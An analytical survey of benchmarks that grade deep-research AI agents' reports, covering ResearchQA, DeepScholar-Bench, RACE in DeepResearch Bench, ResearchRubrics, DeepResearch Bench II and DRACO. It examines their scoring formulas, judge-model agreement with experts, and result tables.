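The team collected surveys from leading journals and conferences in each field. GPT-4.1-mini read sections of them and wrote questions, reference answers and criteria. It also discarded questions likely to have widely varying answers. Discarding them makes grading easier but makes the test narrower than the Japan task. Experts rated 93% of the sampled questions as closed or only partly open.

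Each question has up to eight criteria. About 61% of the criteria come from the surveys, and the model wrote the rest from its own knowledge. For a question about how term frequency in training data affects a model's numerical reasoning, one criterion requires examples of experiments and another requires a concept from a particular 2022 paper. A judge model rates how well the answer covers each criterion on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Coverage is the average rating as a percentage of the maximum.

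The best of the 18 systems, Perplexity's deep-research agent, had 75% coverage. It fully addressed 49% of the criteria requiring comparisons, 48% of those requiring limitations, and less than 11% of those requiring a particular paper. Coverage is higher than these percentages because partly addressed criteria also earn points. An answer that scored 3 out of 4 on every criterion would have 75% coverage without fully addressing any of them.

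The result for citations may look worse than it is, since an answer can often support the same point with a different paper. The result for limitations is more worrying, because a reader who learns what a method achieves but not where it fails could easily choose the wrong method.

Thirty-one annotators with doctoral-level expertise checked samples of the benchmark and judged that 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence, so a good answer could omit the rest. The annotators covered only 8 of the 75 fields, and 15 of them worked on natural language processing, so there is little evidence for the criteria in most other fields. When annotators compared pairs of answers, they agreed with one another 84% of the time. A judge model agreed with them 71% of the time on its own and 74% when it also used the criteria.

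Smaller systems have improved quickly, but the more recent results aren't directly comparable. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with only 8 billion parameters scored 73.7 using a simulated search tool. Its training rewarded the model for meeting similar lists of criteria. *Dr.Credit* (2026), another paper on training research agents, uses 776 of the questions and a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Differences in the questions, the judge or the search tool could easily account for a point or two between papers.

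### DeepScholar-Bench

ResearchQA's coverage score doesn't distinguish facts the agent never found from facts it found but left out. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) scores retrieval and synthesis separately. The agent writes the related-work section of a recent research paper, explaining how earlier research bears on the new work. To do this, it has to find the earlier papers, combine their findings and cite them.

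The benchmark scores knowledge synthesis, retrieval quality and verifiability. An agent that finds the right papers but turns them into a list of disconnected abstracts should do well on retrieval and badly on synthesis. One that writes a persuasive account with poor citations should lose points on verifiability. The team plans to release new tasks every month, and other researchers can use its software to build their own sets from recent papers.

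Writing a related-work section is a realistic test because researchers write them too. But these sections are selective, like the bibliographies in ReportBench, so an agent could score low on synthesis or retrieval because it chose a different emphasis, especially if it is given only the new paper's topic.

Even separate scores don't completely isolate summarisation, because an agent with poor sources has less to synthesise. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) focuses on the stage after retrieval, using published surveys to test how well agents consolidate large amounts of material. The cleanest such test would give every agent the same documents, as TREC did with its 100 search results.

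### Replacing the writer

*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) changes only the writing stage of a deep-research system. It introduces an audit called CLAIMPROBE and a report writer called CLAIMWRITER.

CLAIMPROBE splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, how well the report handles its citations, and recall of necessary facts. Because the comparison is with retrieved evidence, a low recall score points to facts that the system had and didn't use. (DeepHalluBench's noise score looks for neglected evidence too, but it works with clusters of passages.)

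The audit found that strong systems could omit key evidence and attribute claims to the wrong sources even when their rubric scores remained stable. One likely reason is that rubric criteria are often broad. Under a criterion such as "discusses older people's spending on housing", a paragraph would get full credit even if it gave no figures, or gave the right figure with the wrong citation.

CLAIMWRITER extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims that remain linked to their sources. Wu used it to replace the report writers in three existing research systems. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. For example, a hallucination rate of 20% would fall to between 4% and 8%, and a recall of 50% would rise to between 60% and 85%.

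This is strong evidence that these systems lose many facts after retrieval. CLAIMWRITER had no extra searches, so the additional facts must already have been in the retrieved material. If recall rose by a factor of 1.7, the original report contained only about 59% as many necessary facts as the new one. At the low end of the range, it contained about 83% as many. These are minimum estimates of the loss, since CLAIMWRITER probably misses some facts too.

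The experiment doesn't show that retrieval is good enough, because it measures recall only against the evidence the agent retrieved. A report could have perfect recall on this measure and still miss half of what the user needs.

It is also unclear whether the loss in the writing stage occurs because the writer uses good material badly or because the summaries it receives have already dropped the important facts. Extracting facts directly from the sources could help with both problems. Hirsch and colleagues found that in the two systems with stronger models, the component that assembled the report mostly made citation errors, while in the system with a smaller model, every stage fabricated content. A better writer might be enough to fix the stronger systems, but the weaker one would also need more reliable notes.

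Overall report quality scores stayed about the same with CLAIMWRITER, even though the reports had more of the necessary facts and far fewer hallucinations. The score may not be very sensitive to either, or the reports may have become less readable or less analytical, canceling out the gains. A test with human readers could help separate these explanations. CLAIMWRITER also has an advantage in the audit, because both come from the same project and treat a report as a set of claims linked to evidence.

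The links between claims and sources also help with revision. If a statistics office corrects a population figure, CLAIMWRITER can find the claims that depend on that figure and change only those passages. In Wu's tests, it carried changed facts into the revised report more often than the other update methods and used fewer resources.

### When sources contradict each other

So far, the examples have treated each necessary fact as something the sources agree on. Suppose instead that one projection puts the number of people over 65 in Japan in 2040 at 39 million and another puts it at 37 million. An agent could handle this in at least three ways:

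- It gives 39 million and cites the first projection.
- It gives 39 million in the introduction and 37 million in the section on housing, each with a correct citation.
- It gives both figures and explains that the projections make different assumptions about life expectancy.

Every statement in all three reports could be faithful to its source. If both figures are on the nugget list, the second report has perfect recall even though it contradicts itself. A benchmark can reward the third report only if its nugget list includes the disagreement or the reason for it.

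Yu and colleagues count a report as good only if the retrieved evidence supports it, it is consistent across its sources, and it completes the task, so high completeness can't make up for an unexplained contradiction. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes "contradiction transparency" as one of four measures of how easily a reader can audit a report. The other three are how many claims have a traceable source, whether those sources support the claims, and how much effort the checking takes.

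Judge models don't yet seem reliable at finding this fault in individual reports. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which derives grading criteria from expert reports, includes a rule about how a report treats important conflicts and uncertainties. Two judge models ranked the agents in a fairly similar order on this rule (tau of 0.69), but they agreed much less on which reports had broken it (kappa of at most 0.29). One judge found a problem on only 2.1% of questions. The judges also had no web access, and if a report leaves out the conflicting projection, a judge that sees only the report has no good way to detect the conflict.

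A cautiously worded report can still leave out opposing views. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that deep-research modes gave less overconfident answers to debate questions, but the answers were still highly one-sided. A report can describe a forecast as uncertain without mentioning an opposing forecast.

Agents may also settle on one side before they start writing. *DeepRewind* (2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o initial evidence that was supportive, contradictory, distracting or neutral, then measuring how often the agent avoided adopting a planted claim before finding independent support on the web. DeepRewind's method, which checks an agent's conclusions before it commits to them and lets it go back to an earlier point, raised this rate by an average of 29.5 percentage points, and by 37.8 points when the early evidence was contradictory. However, recall of the reference findings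 rose by only about 4 points across the supportive, contradictory and distracting conditions, so avoiding early commitment did not by itself bring many more of the right facts into the report.

Some disagreements between sources don't belong in a report. If the 37 million figure comes from an old projection that the same institute has since replaced with 39 million, mentioning both may only confuse the reader. The figures may also cover different groups, such as all residents and Japanese citizens only. To grade such cases fairly, a benchmark needs experts to read the conflicting sources and decide whether the conflict is real, whether it affects the answer, and what the report should say about it.

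## Scoring a report against a reference report

Scores for citations, plans and retained facts each cover only part of a report. Someone choosing between two agents usually also wants to know which one writes better reports overall. The simplest method is to give a judge model the task and a report and ask for a mark. In early experiments for DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues found that judges scoring one report at a time tended to give every report high marks, which hid real differences in quality.

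They don't explain why, but there are two likely reasons. A mark of 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning without another report for comparison, and most agents' reports are long, fluent and neatly organized. Omissions are also hard to spot in a single report. A judge may not notice that a report on Japan's elderly market has nothing on changing habits until it reads another report with a section on them.

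DeepResearch Bench measures report quality with RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). The judge reads the new report alongside a reference report and scores both.

### How RACE works

The judge first reads the task and weights four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights. Du and colleagues chose the four dimensions themselves because criteria that a model writes from scratch can stray far from the test's purpose.

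Within each dimension, the judge then writes criteria for that task, with weights that add up to 1. A cleaning step removes the citation formatting from the reports, since long or complicated citations can affect the marks. FACT scores the citations separately. Finally, the judge reads the two reports and marks both on every criterion.

If T is the new report's weighted mark and R is the reference's:

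score = T ÷ (T + R)

Suppose that for the Japan task, comprehensiveness has three criteria: population projections (weight 0.4), spending in each category (0.4), and willingness to spend and changing habits (0.2). The new report gets 9, 8 and 4, so its mark for comprehensiveness is 3.6 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 7.6. The reference gets 8 on everything.

| Dimension | Weight | New report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
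| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Depth | 0.35 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| **Weighted mark** | | **8.38** | **8.00** |

The score is 8.38 ÷ 16.38, or 0.512, which the leaderboard would show as 51.2. If the new report had covered habits as well as the reference did, it would have scored 51.9. Neglecting something the user explicitly asked for therefore lowers the score by only 0.7 points here, although the judge might also take off marks under instruction-following.

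### Reading the scores

The formula squeezes most scores into a narrow range around 0.50.

| New report's mark | Reference's mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 |

A report with twice the reference's mark scores 0.67. If the highest possible mark is 10 and the reference gets 8, a perfect report scores 0.56. The same improvement in marks adds less to the score as reports get better. With a reference at 8, going from 4 to 5 adds about 0.05, while going from 8 to 9 adds about 0.03.

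A score of 50 means that the report and the reference received equal marks, while a score of 45 means that the report's mark was 82% of the reference's (0.45 ÷ 0.55). Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences, but they understate the gap between these scores by comparing them to human marks of 100 and 90.

RACE scores also can't be compared with scores from other benchmarks. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a RACE score of 53.1 for DualGraph, a research agent that keeps a map of its knowledge separate from its report outline. This score means its reports got marks about 13% higher than the references. On another benchmark, DeepResearchGym, a version running on GPT-4.1 averaged 94.3, which leaves very little room for a better agent to show an improvement.

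The judge scores the reference report again alongside each new report, so the reference's score can change. It might get 8 next to a weak report and 7 next to a strong one. This may help the judge separate good reports from bad ones, but it means that reports aren't all compared with the same reference score.

In the first results, from spring 2025, OpenAI's agent scored lower than Gemini's overall but slightly higher on instruction-following. Du and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the judge can distinguish between the dimensions, but the instruction-following lead was only 0.09 points, which is very weak evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search provides better evidence because it scored 35.1 on instruction-following and 22.8 on depth.

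### How well RACE matches experts

The conference version of the paper describes the benchmark's methods as "highly aligned with expert judges". To test RACE, Du and colleagues collected reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks. Three experts scored the reports for each task, using only basic criteria. More than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant knowledge took part, and none handled more than three tasks. Du and colleagues did not run a similar test on the English half of the benchmark.

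The first column of numbers below shows the share of report pairs for which a method and an expert preferred the same report. The second shows the correlation between the method's average scores for the four agents and the experts' averages.

| Method | Agreement on pairs | Correlation across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt asking for a score | 58.9% | 0.989 |
| RACE without a reference | 66.6% | 0.975 |
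| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% | 0.987 |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.6% | 0.972 |
| RACE without weights | 71.1% | 0.997 |
| Full RACE | 71.3% | 0.995 |
| Experts with one another | 68.4% | – |

Adding the reference raised agreement by almost 5 points. The criteria seem to matter more, since RACE without a reference was nearly 8 points better than the plain prompt. The weights made hardly any difference. The agreement figures are all consistent with a total of 900 comparisons (50 tasks, six pairs of reports per task and three experts), which would mean the weights changed the result in only two. Because the comparisons come from just 50 tasks, differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

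RACE matched individual experts on 71.3% of report pairs, while the experts matched one another on 68.4%, but this doesn't show that RACE judges better than an expert. Suppose two experts prefer report A and the third prefers report B. Only one of the three pairings of experts agrees, while a judge that picks A matches two of the three experts. If ties were rare, 68.4% agreement means the experts were unanimous on about 53% of report pairs. A judge that always sided with the majority would then match individual experts 84% of the time, well above RACE's rate.

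The correlation of 0.995 is weak evidence, since it depends on only four averages. When some agents are clearly better than others, almost any sensible method will produce a high correlation. The plain prompt reached 0.989, higher than RACE without a reference, even though it disagreed with the experts on 41% of pairs.

Du and colleagues also calculated correlations within each task of about 0.60, after dropping 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' scores were too inconsistent. Dropping them is reasonable if the aim is to compare RACE with a reliable human standard. But users also ask questions on which experts disagree, and the 0.60 doesn't apply to those. The agreement figures in the table appear to include all 50 tasks.

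### Did Gemini have an advantage?

In the original test, Google's Gemini deep-research agent ranked first, but it had also written the reference reports in April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Judge models can give higher scores to text from their own model family, so the result needed checking with a different judge.

The choice of Gemini as judge was also close. Gemini matched the experts on 71.3% of pairs, compared with 70.9% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 70.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.1% for OpenAI's o3. At 4 cents per task, o4-mini cost less than a third as much as Gemini.

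In May 2026, Du and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 as the official judge and promised to rescore the original results. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), about a research agent from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, includes the official scores as of September 14.

| Agent | Gemini as judge, 2025 | GPT-5.5 as judge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 50.0 |
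| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 47.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 43.1 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 41.2 |

With an OpenAI model as judge, the order stayed the same and Gemini's lead over OpenAI grew slightly. This is good evidence that bias toward the judge's own model family didn't decide the ranking.

The references could still have helped Gemini, because its agent wrote them in 2025. A judge that reads two reports side by side may mark one down for lacking something the other has, even if the task doesn't require it. Gemini's newer reports are likely to cover similar material to the references and organize it in similar ways. Its score of almost exactly 50 is what one would expect from comparing an agent's reports with its own earlier work. Running the same test with references from another agent, or from people, would show how much this matters.

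The order of the two reports also affects the result. Reversing it lowered RACE's agreement with the experts from 71.3% to 69.6%. In their tests of CompareDR, Wu and colleagues found that swapping the reports changed the winner in 6.5% of judgments. They score each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of comparisons.

### Detecting small improvements

A method that ranks agents correctly over 100 tasks may still be poor at judging a single report. Wu and colleagues took one report for each of their 40 tasks and had a coding agent write a better version, a worse version, and a different but equally good version. People checked that the changes had worked. They then scored the original and each revision separately with RACE, using GPT-5.5 as the judge, to see whether the score moved in the right direction.

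| Method | Improvements recognized | Declines recognized | Equal quality recognized | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 | 41% |
| Marking each report alone | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 | 41% |
| CompareDR's evaluator | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 65% |

Random guessing would get about 33% right. RACE's 41% is somewhat inflated, because the team used these same revisions to choose the cutoff for a meaningful change in score. The other two methods had the same advantage.

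RACE probably struggles because its judge compares the original and the revision separately with the reference, rather than with each other. Random variation in either comparison can hide a small difference between the two reports. CompareDR's evaluator compares reports directly and also scores them individually.

The test is difficult for RACE because the revisions probably differed less from the original than two agents' reports differ from each other. They kept the original's facts and topics and mostly changed the analysis, wording or presentation. RACE also used a different judge model from the other two methods. Still, if a developer edits a report and its RACE score rises by half a point, that is little reason to think the report improved.

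Direct comparison can work well even without criteria. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 two reports and asked which was better, its choice matched a human reviewer's on 84% of 80 pairs. Scoring each report with the method from its task's benchmark matched the reviewer on only 64%. Most of those methods were lists of criteria, and only 12 pairs came from DeepResearch Bench, so the 64% is not a fair estimate for RACE. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) also suggests asking the judge which of two reports it prefers, so that it doesn't have to score each one separately.

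The advantage of using a reference is that it requires fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair of nine agents takes 36 comparisons per task, while comparing each agent with a reference takes nine. Direct comparison doesn't have to cover every pair, though. Wu and colleagues simulated adding a new agent to six existing ones and comparing it with only two of them on each task. Its final score was within about 0.3 points of the full result on average, and the evaluation used 64% fewer tokens.

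### What a good reference adds

In RACE, the reference is another agent's report and may be mediocre. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses references written mostly by professional writers. Its tasks cover fiction, essays, reports and contracts, and the models have no web access. The team started with finished texts and wrote instructions that could have produced them. In 10.5% of cases, people preferred a model's version to the human text, so that version became the reference.

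The team had 36 experts rate texts written by models, then checked whether a judge model ranked pairs of those texts in the same order as the experts. The team repeated the test after removing either the rubric or the reference from the judge's instructions.

| Task | Full instructions | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Expanding an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
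| Editing a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Writing a complete text | 92% | 72% | 56% |

For complete texts, removing the reference lowered agreement by 36 points, leaving the judge barely better than random guessing. The effect in RACE was about 5 points. The samples are small (every figure is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 pairs per task), but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The quality of the references may explain some of the gap. A more important reason could be that each of RAVEL's instructions describes its reference, so a text that resembles the reference is likely to follow the instruction. The Japan task doesn't describe a particular report, and a judge given one good report as the reference might undervalue an equally good one that takes a different approach. RAVEL is good evidence that references help when there is a clear example to follow, but it doesn't show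 that professionally written references would improve RACE by the same amount.

### Asking people to approve the scores

Another way to check a judge is to show people its scores and ask whether they agree. For example, five reviewers might endorse 97% of the scores.

That would look far better than the 71% agreement in the RACE study, but it is a much easier test. Experts in the RACE study scored the reports without seeing the judge's marks. A reviewer who sees a mark of 8 only has to decide whether it is reasonable, and might have accepted a 7 or a 9 too. Seeing the mark may also influence the reviewer's own opinion. If the judge gives one report 8 and another 7, a reviewer could approve both marks even if they would have ranked the reports the other way around when scoring them first.

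Such a review can catch serious mistakes, such as a judge giving credit for a section that doesn't exist, but it can't show that the judge ranks good reports correctly. A simple control would be to include some scores that the researchers had secretly changed by two points. The 97% would mean very little if the reviewers also endorsed 90% of the altered scores, and much more if they rejected most of them.

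### Comparing scores over time

The table shows a selection of scores from September 2026, all with GPT-5.5 as the judge and Gemini's 2025 reports as references.

| Agent | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch | 56.0 | Official leaderboard |
| Cellcog Max | 55.8 | Official leaderboard |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.3 | Meituan |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55.0 | Meituan |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.4 | Meituan |
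| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 50.2 | Meituan |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, from 2025 | 50.0 | Official leaderboard |

The leading agent's score of 56 means its marks were about 27% higher than the reference's. ChatGPT led the newer Gemini agent by less than 5 points, which corresponds to marks about 21% higher. Meituan put its own agent 0.3 points ahead of ChatGPT, but says its results don't establish statistical significance. It also didn't have scores for every agent on every task.

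The top two scores were higher five months earlier, in April, when Du and colleagues listed Xiaoyi DeepResearch at 57.0 and Cellcog Max at 56.7, with Gemini as the judge. The benchmark's team has since changed both the judge and how it cleans reports before grading, so the lower scores don't mean that agents got worse, and the team put the old and new scores on separate leaderboards. With the new judge, the four original agents scored about a point higher than in the 2025 paper, while Cellcog Max scored 0.9 points lower than in April. The new judge may give strong reports lower scores, or Cellcog's makers may have submitted different reports. The change in cleaning may also explain part of the difference.

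Du and colleagues had to replace Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because Google had announced that it would retire the model in June 2026. They tested three models on the reports from their human study and chose GPT-5.5, which agreed with the experts on 73.0% of pairs, slightly more than the old judge had. The correlation across the four agents fell from 0.995 to 0.897, but with so few agents, a change in one agent's average could account for much of the drop.

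Changing the judge can also change the ranking. Wu and colleagues had three judge models score four agents with CompareDR's method. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 ranked the agents identically, but Gemini 2.5 Pro moved LongCat above OpenAI and Claude and scored reports 4.4 points higher on average. The four original agents on DeepResearch Bench kept their order under a new judge, but most of the gaps between them were large. The leading agents are now within a point of each other, so their order could easily change.

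The best solution is to save the reports and rescore them all with each new judge. Du and colleagues promised to do this for the agents in their paper, but asked other teams to resubmit their entries to stay on the leaderboard. Meituan doesn't list Xiaoyi's agent, so we can't tell from its list whether newer agents have passed Xiaoyi's.

Keeping the same references makes scores easier to compare over time, but the references go out of date. A report from late 2026 may have newer population figures than a reference from April 2025, and the judge has to choose between them. *DeepResearch RewardBench* describes a judge that labelled a real record set by the film *Nezha 2* as fabricated because it had no information about the record. An up-to-date report could lose marks in the same way.

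Replacing the references with better ones would lower most scores. If a report scores 0.55 against an old reference, its mark is 1.22 times the reference's. If the new reference's mark is 1.1 times the old one's, the report's mark is 1.11 times the new reference's, and its score falls to 0.526. This conversion is approximate because the judge marks the reference again in every comparison. Benchmark developers could measure the change directly by having the same judge score saved reports against both the old and the new references.

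## Scoring a report against a list of criteria

Before anyone grades a report, a rubric specifies which parts of a good answer matter most, whereas a reference report only gives the judge something to compare with. RACE's judge also uses criteria but writes them itself. In the benchmarks below, people write or check the criteria in advance, so anyone can read them, dispute them or look up the verdict on any one of them.

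### From criteria to a score

Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes an error. Suppose the rubric for the Japan task has four:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives official projections of the number of older people up to 2050 | +5 |
| Estimates the size of each market | +3 |
| Discusses how willingness to spend may change | +2 |
| Treats spending per household as spending per person | −4 |

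The score is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the most points a report could earn:

score = Σ(weight × mark) ÷ Σ(positive weights)

The mark is 1 if the criterion applies to the report and 0 if it doesn't. A report that meets the first two criteria, misses the third and commits the error scores (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Without the error, it would score 0.8.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with weights from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, which means that getting one wrong makes the report fundamentally flawed or even harmful. The total can hide such a failure. In the example, a report that meets only the first criterion scores 0.5, and so does one that misses it but meets the next two. Anyone relying on the report should therefore check the mandatory criteria separately.

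*DRACO* uses the same formula but turns negative scores into zero. It also has much larger penalties, from −50 to −500 for harmful medical advice. Its medical tasks each have about 29 positive criteria worth at most 20 points apiece, so a penalty of 500 would reduce almost any score to zero. But a zero on one of 100 tasks lowers an agent's average by at most one percentage point, so an agent could give dangerous advice once and still rank first.

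DRACO also publishes an unweighted pass rate, which counts every criterion the report meets and every error it avoids. The report that scored 0.4 has a pass rate of 2 out of 4, or 50%. An empty report would avoid every error, so on DRACO it would have a pass rate of about 11% and a score of zero.

### ResearchRubrics

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, built ResearchRubrics around 101 tasks in nine categories, including history, consumer research and business planning. One person wrote each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. They wrote 2,593 criteria without help from language models. The work took more than 2,800 hours. The writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists in them.

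Some criteria cover what the user explicitly asked for. Others cover implicit requirements, which a well-informed reader would expect anyway, such as a mention of side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The rest deal with synthesis, references, clarity and following instructions.

The table shows average scores with partial credit, which gives a partly met criterion half its weight, and with yes/no marks, which give it nothing.

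| Agent (2025) | Partial credit | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the agents fell short mainly because they missed implicit requirements and reasoned poorly about what they had found. Implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures. This is a share of all failures rather than a failure rate, so it partly reflects how many criteria each group contains. Implicit requirements are one of the two largest groups, so they would account for many of the failures even if they were no harder than the rest. Most of the failures on implicit requirements were on optional criteria, which suggests the agents usually covered the basics and missed finer points.

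Scores drop on tasks with long chains of reasoning, but not by enough to justify the team's description of a "universal performance collapse". For the tasks with the deepest reasoning, *DRBench Pro* reproduces scores of 60% for Gemini, 58% for OpenAI and 48% for Perplexity. These are about 1 to 2 points below the agents' overall yes/no scores, or 8 to 9 points below their scores with partial credit.

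More recent results are hard to compare. Using its own search tools, *Dr.Credit* reports a score of 58.0 for Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That is slightly below the yes/no scores of the two best agents from 2025, but differences in the tools or the judge could easily explain the gap.

### Yes/no marks or partial credit?

Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three judge models with those of nine people who graded the 303 reports from the three agents. The models' macro F1 against the human verdicts was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no marks, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three possible verdicts.

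Much of that drop can occur without any change in the judge's behavior. Suppose a person and a judge model both grade the same 100 criteria:

| Person's verdict | Judge: met | Judge: partly met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 48 | 9 | 3 |
| Partly met | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Not met | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The F1 scores are 0.80 for "met", 0.25 for "partly met" and 0.55 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.53. Counting "partly met" as "not met", as the ResearchRubrics study did, raises macro F1 to 0.75 with the same verdicts. The 12 cases in which one grader chose "partly met" and the other "not met" no longer count as disagreements. Random guessing also scores higher with two equally common verdicts (0.50) than with three (0.33).

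The middle verdict is also harder to apply. If a report estimates three of the four markets in detail and mentions the fourth in passing, one careful reader might call the criterion met and another partly met. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell the agents apart. Their results support this, since yes/no marks ranked the three agents in the same order and slightly widened the gap between the best and worst.

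Yes/no scoring counts a near miss the same as a complete omission. The gaps between the two sets of scores imply that Gemini earned half credit on roughly 12% of the available points and Perplexity on about 16%. A developer whose agent improved from covering none of the four markets to covering three would see no change in the yes/no score. Penalties have the opposite problem, because a report that only partly commits an error loses no points.

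Splitting a broad criterion into several narrow ones avoids much of this. For example, a grader can easily mark yes or no on four criteria like "Estimates the size of the clothing market", one for each market. A report that covers three of the four markets then gets three quarters of the credit.

Yes/no marks also make it easy to see what changes when an agent revises a report. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) does this on 50 DRACO tasks with two measures:

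incorporation rate = criteria newly met ÷ criteria previously unmet

regression rate = criteria lost ÷ criteria previously met

Suppose a report meets 24 of 40 criteria, and its revision gains eight of the 16 it had missed but loses six of the 24 it had met. The incorporation rate is 50% and the regression rate is 25%. The total rises by only two criteria, which does not show how much the revision changed.

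### DeepResearch Bench II

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, split their criteria much more finely. They started with the subjects in the original DeepResearch Bench and looked for expert-written articles on similar questions in journals, conference proceedings and institutional reports. They kept 132 articles that relied on public information and drew conclusions from it, then made a task from each. Half of the tasks are in English and half in Chinese. The criteria came from a four-stage process:

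1. A language model wrote the task and a list of criteria based on the article.
2. A judge model graded the article against its own list. If the article met fewer than 90% of the criteria for either information or analysis, the first model had probably invented some of them and had to start again.
3. Annotators removed redundant and illogical criteria and clarified the wording.
4. Subject specialists spent more than 400 hours checking whether the criteria were necessary and matched the article.

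The result is 9,430 criteria, an average of 71 per task, compared with 26 for ResearchRubrics and three to five for FINDER's checklists. The specialists spent an average of about two and a half minutes per criterion, far less than for ResearchRubrics, but they were reviewing criteria rather than writing them.

Each criterion has to contain the answer, so that the judge only has to find it in the report. For example, one requires that the report "stated that labor loss in small cities is due to job-structure mismatch". If the criterion were only "gave reasons for labor loss", a report with the wrong reason would also pass, unless the judge knew the reason was wrong.

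All criteria count equally, and a task's score is the share of them that the report meets. The scoring does not penalize errors, so a false statement lowers the score only if it replaces a required one. The table shows five of the eight agents from November 2025.

| Agent | Information recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 40.0% | 49.9% | 89.2% | 45.4% |
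| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 39.1% | 48.9% | 91.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 34.9% | 51.9% | 90.2% | 42.0% |
| Perplexity Research | 33.1% | 44.5% | 79.3% | 38.6% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 23.0% | 35.9% | 86.1% | 29.9% |

The reports were well organized but left out more than half of the required information. The totals are close to the recall scores, and recall appears to make up about three quarters of the total, judging from all eight agents' results. For readers who care more about analysis, the analysis scores are more useful than the totals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on them.

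Li and colleagues describe the results as a substantial gap between agents and human experts, but they didn't ask other experts to write reports for the same tasks. The source article scores well almost automatically because the criteria came from it. A second expert would choose some different facts and might also score well below 100%. A score of 45% therefore measures how much of one expert's article an agent independently reproduced, but not how much worse the agent is than an expert.

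The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people on 92% of criteria in ten reports and had an F1 score of 0.90. This suggests that criteria containing the answer are easier to check, although ten reports is a small sample and the team used the same reports to choose the judge. Grading 50 criteria at a time cost about 25 cents per task, while grading five at a time cost 83 cents and was slightly less accurate.

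Scores have since passed 50%. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, runs a *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard with a top score of 56.1%. Its version of the benchmark has 130 tasks, two fewer than the original, and 9,287 criteria. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable with the original ones, but the difference of nearly 11 points is much larger than dropping two tasks could explain.

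### DRACO

Perplexity built DRACO's 100 tasks from a sample of 1,000 English requests made in September and October 2025. In each case, the user had expressed dissatisfaction with the answer or given it a thumbs-down. A language model then made the requests more specific, for example by adding a professional role for the user, a range of years or more companies to compare. Perplexity kept only difficult tasks with a limited scope, for which several experts should agree on what makes a good answer.

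For each task, an expert spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting a rubric with help from a language model, and a second expert reviewed it. The team then tested Perplexity's own agent on the task. If the agent scored above 90%, the first expert had to revise the task or the rubric. About 45% of the tasks needed this revision. The 26 experts who helped write the rubrics included doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. About half of the 3,934 criteria check facts, and 415 describe errors.

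Perplexity's system ranked first with each of the three judge models:

| System | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (running on Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (running on Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
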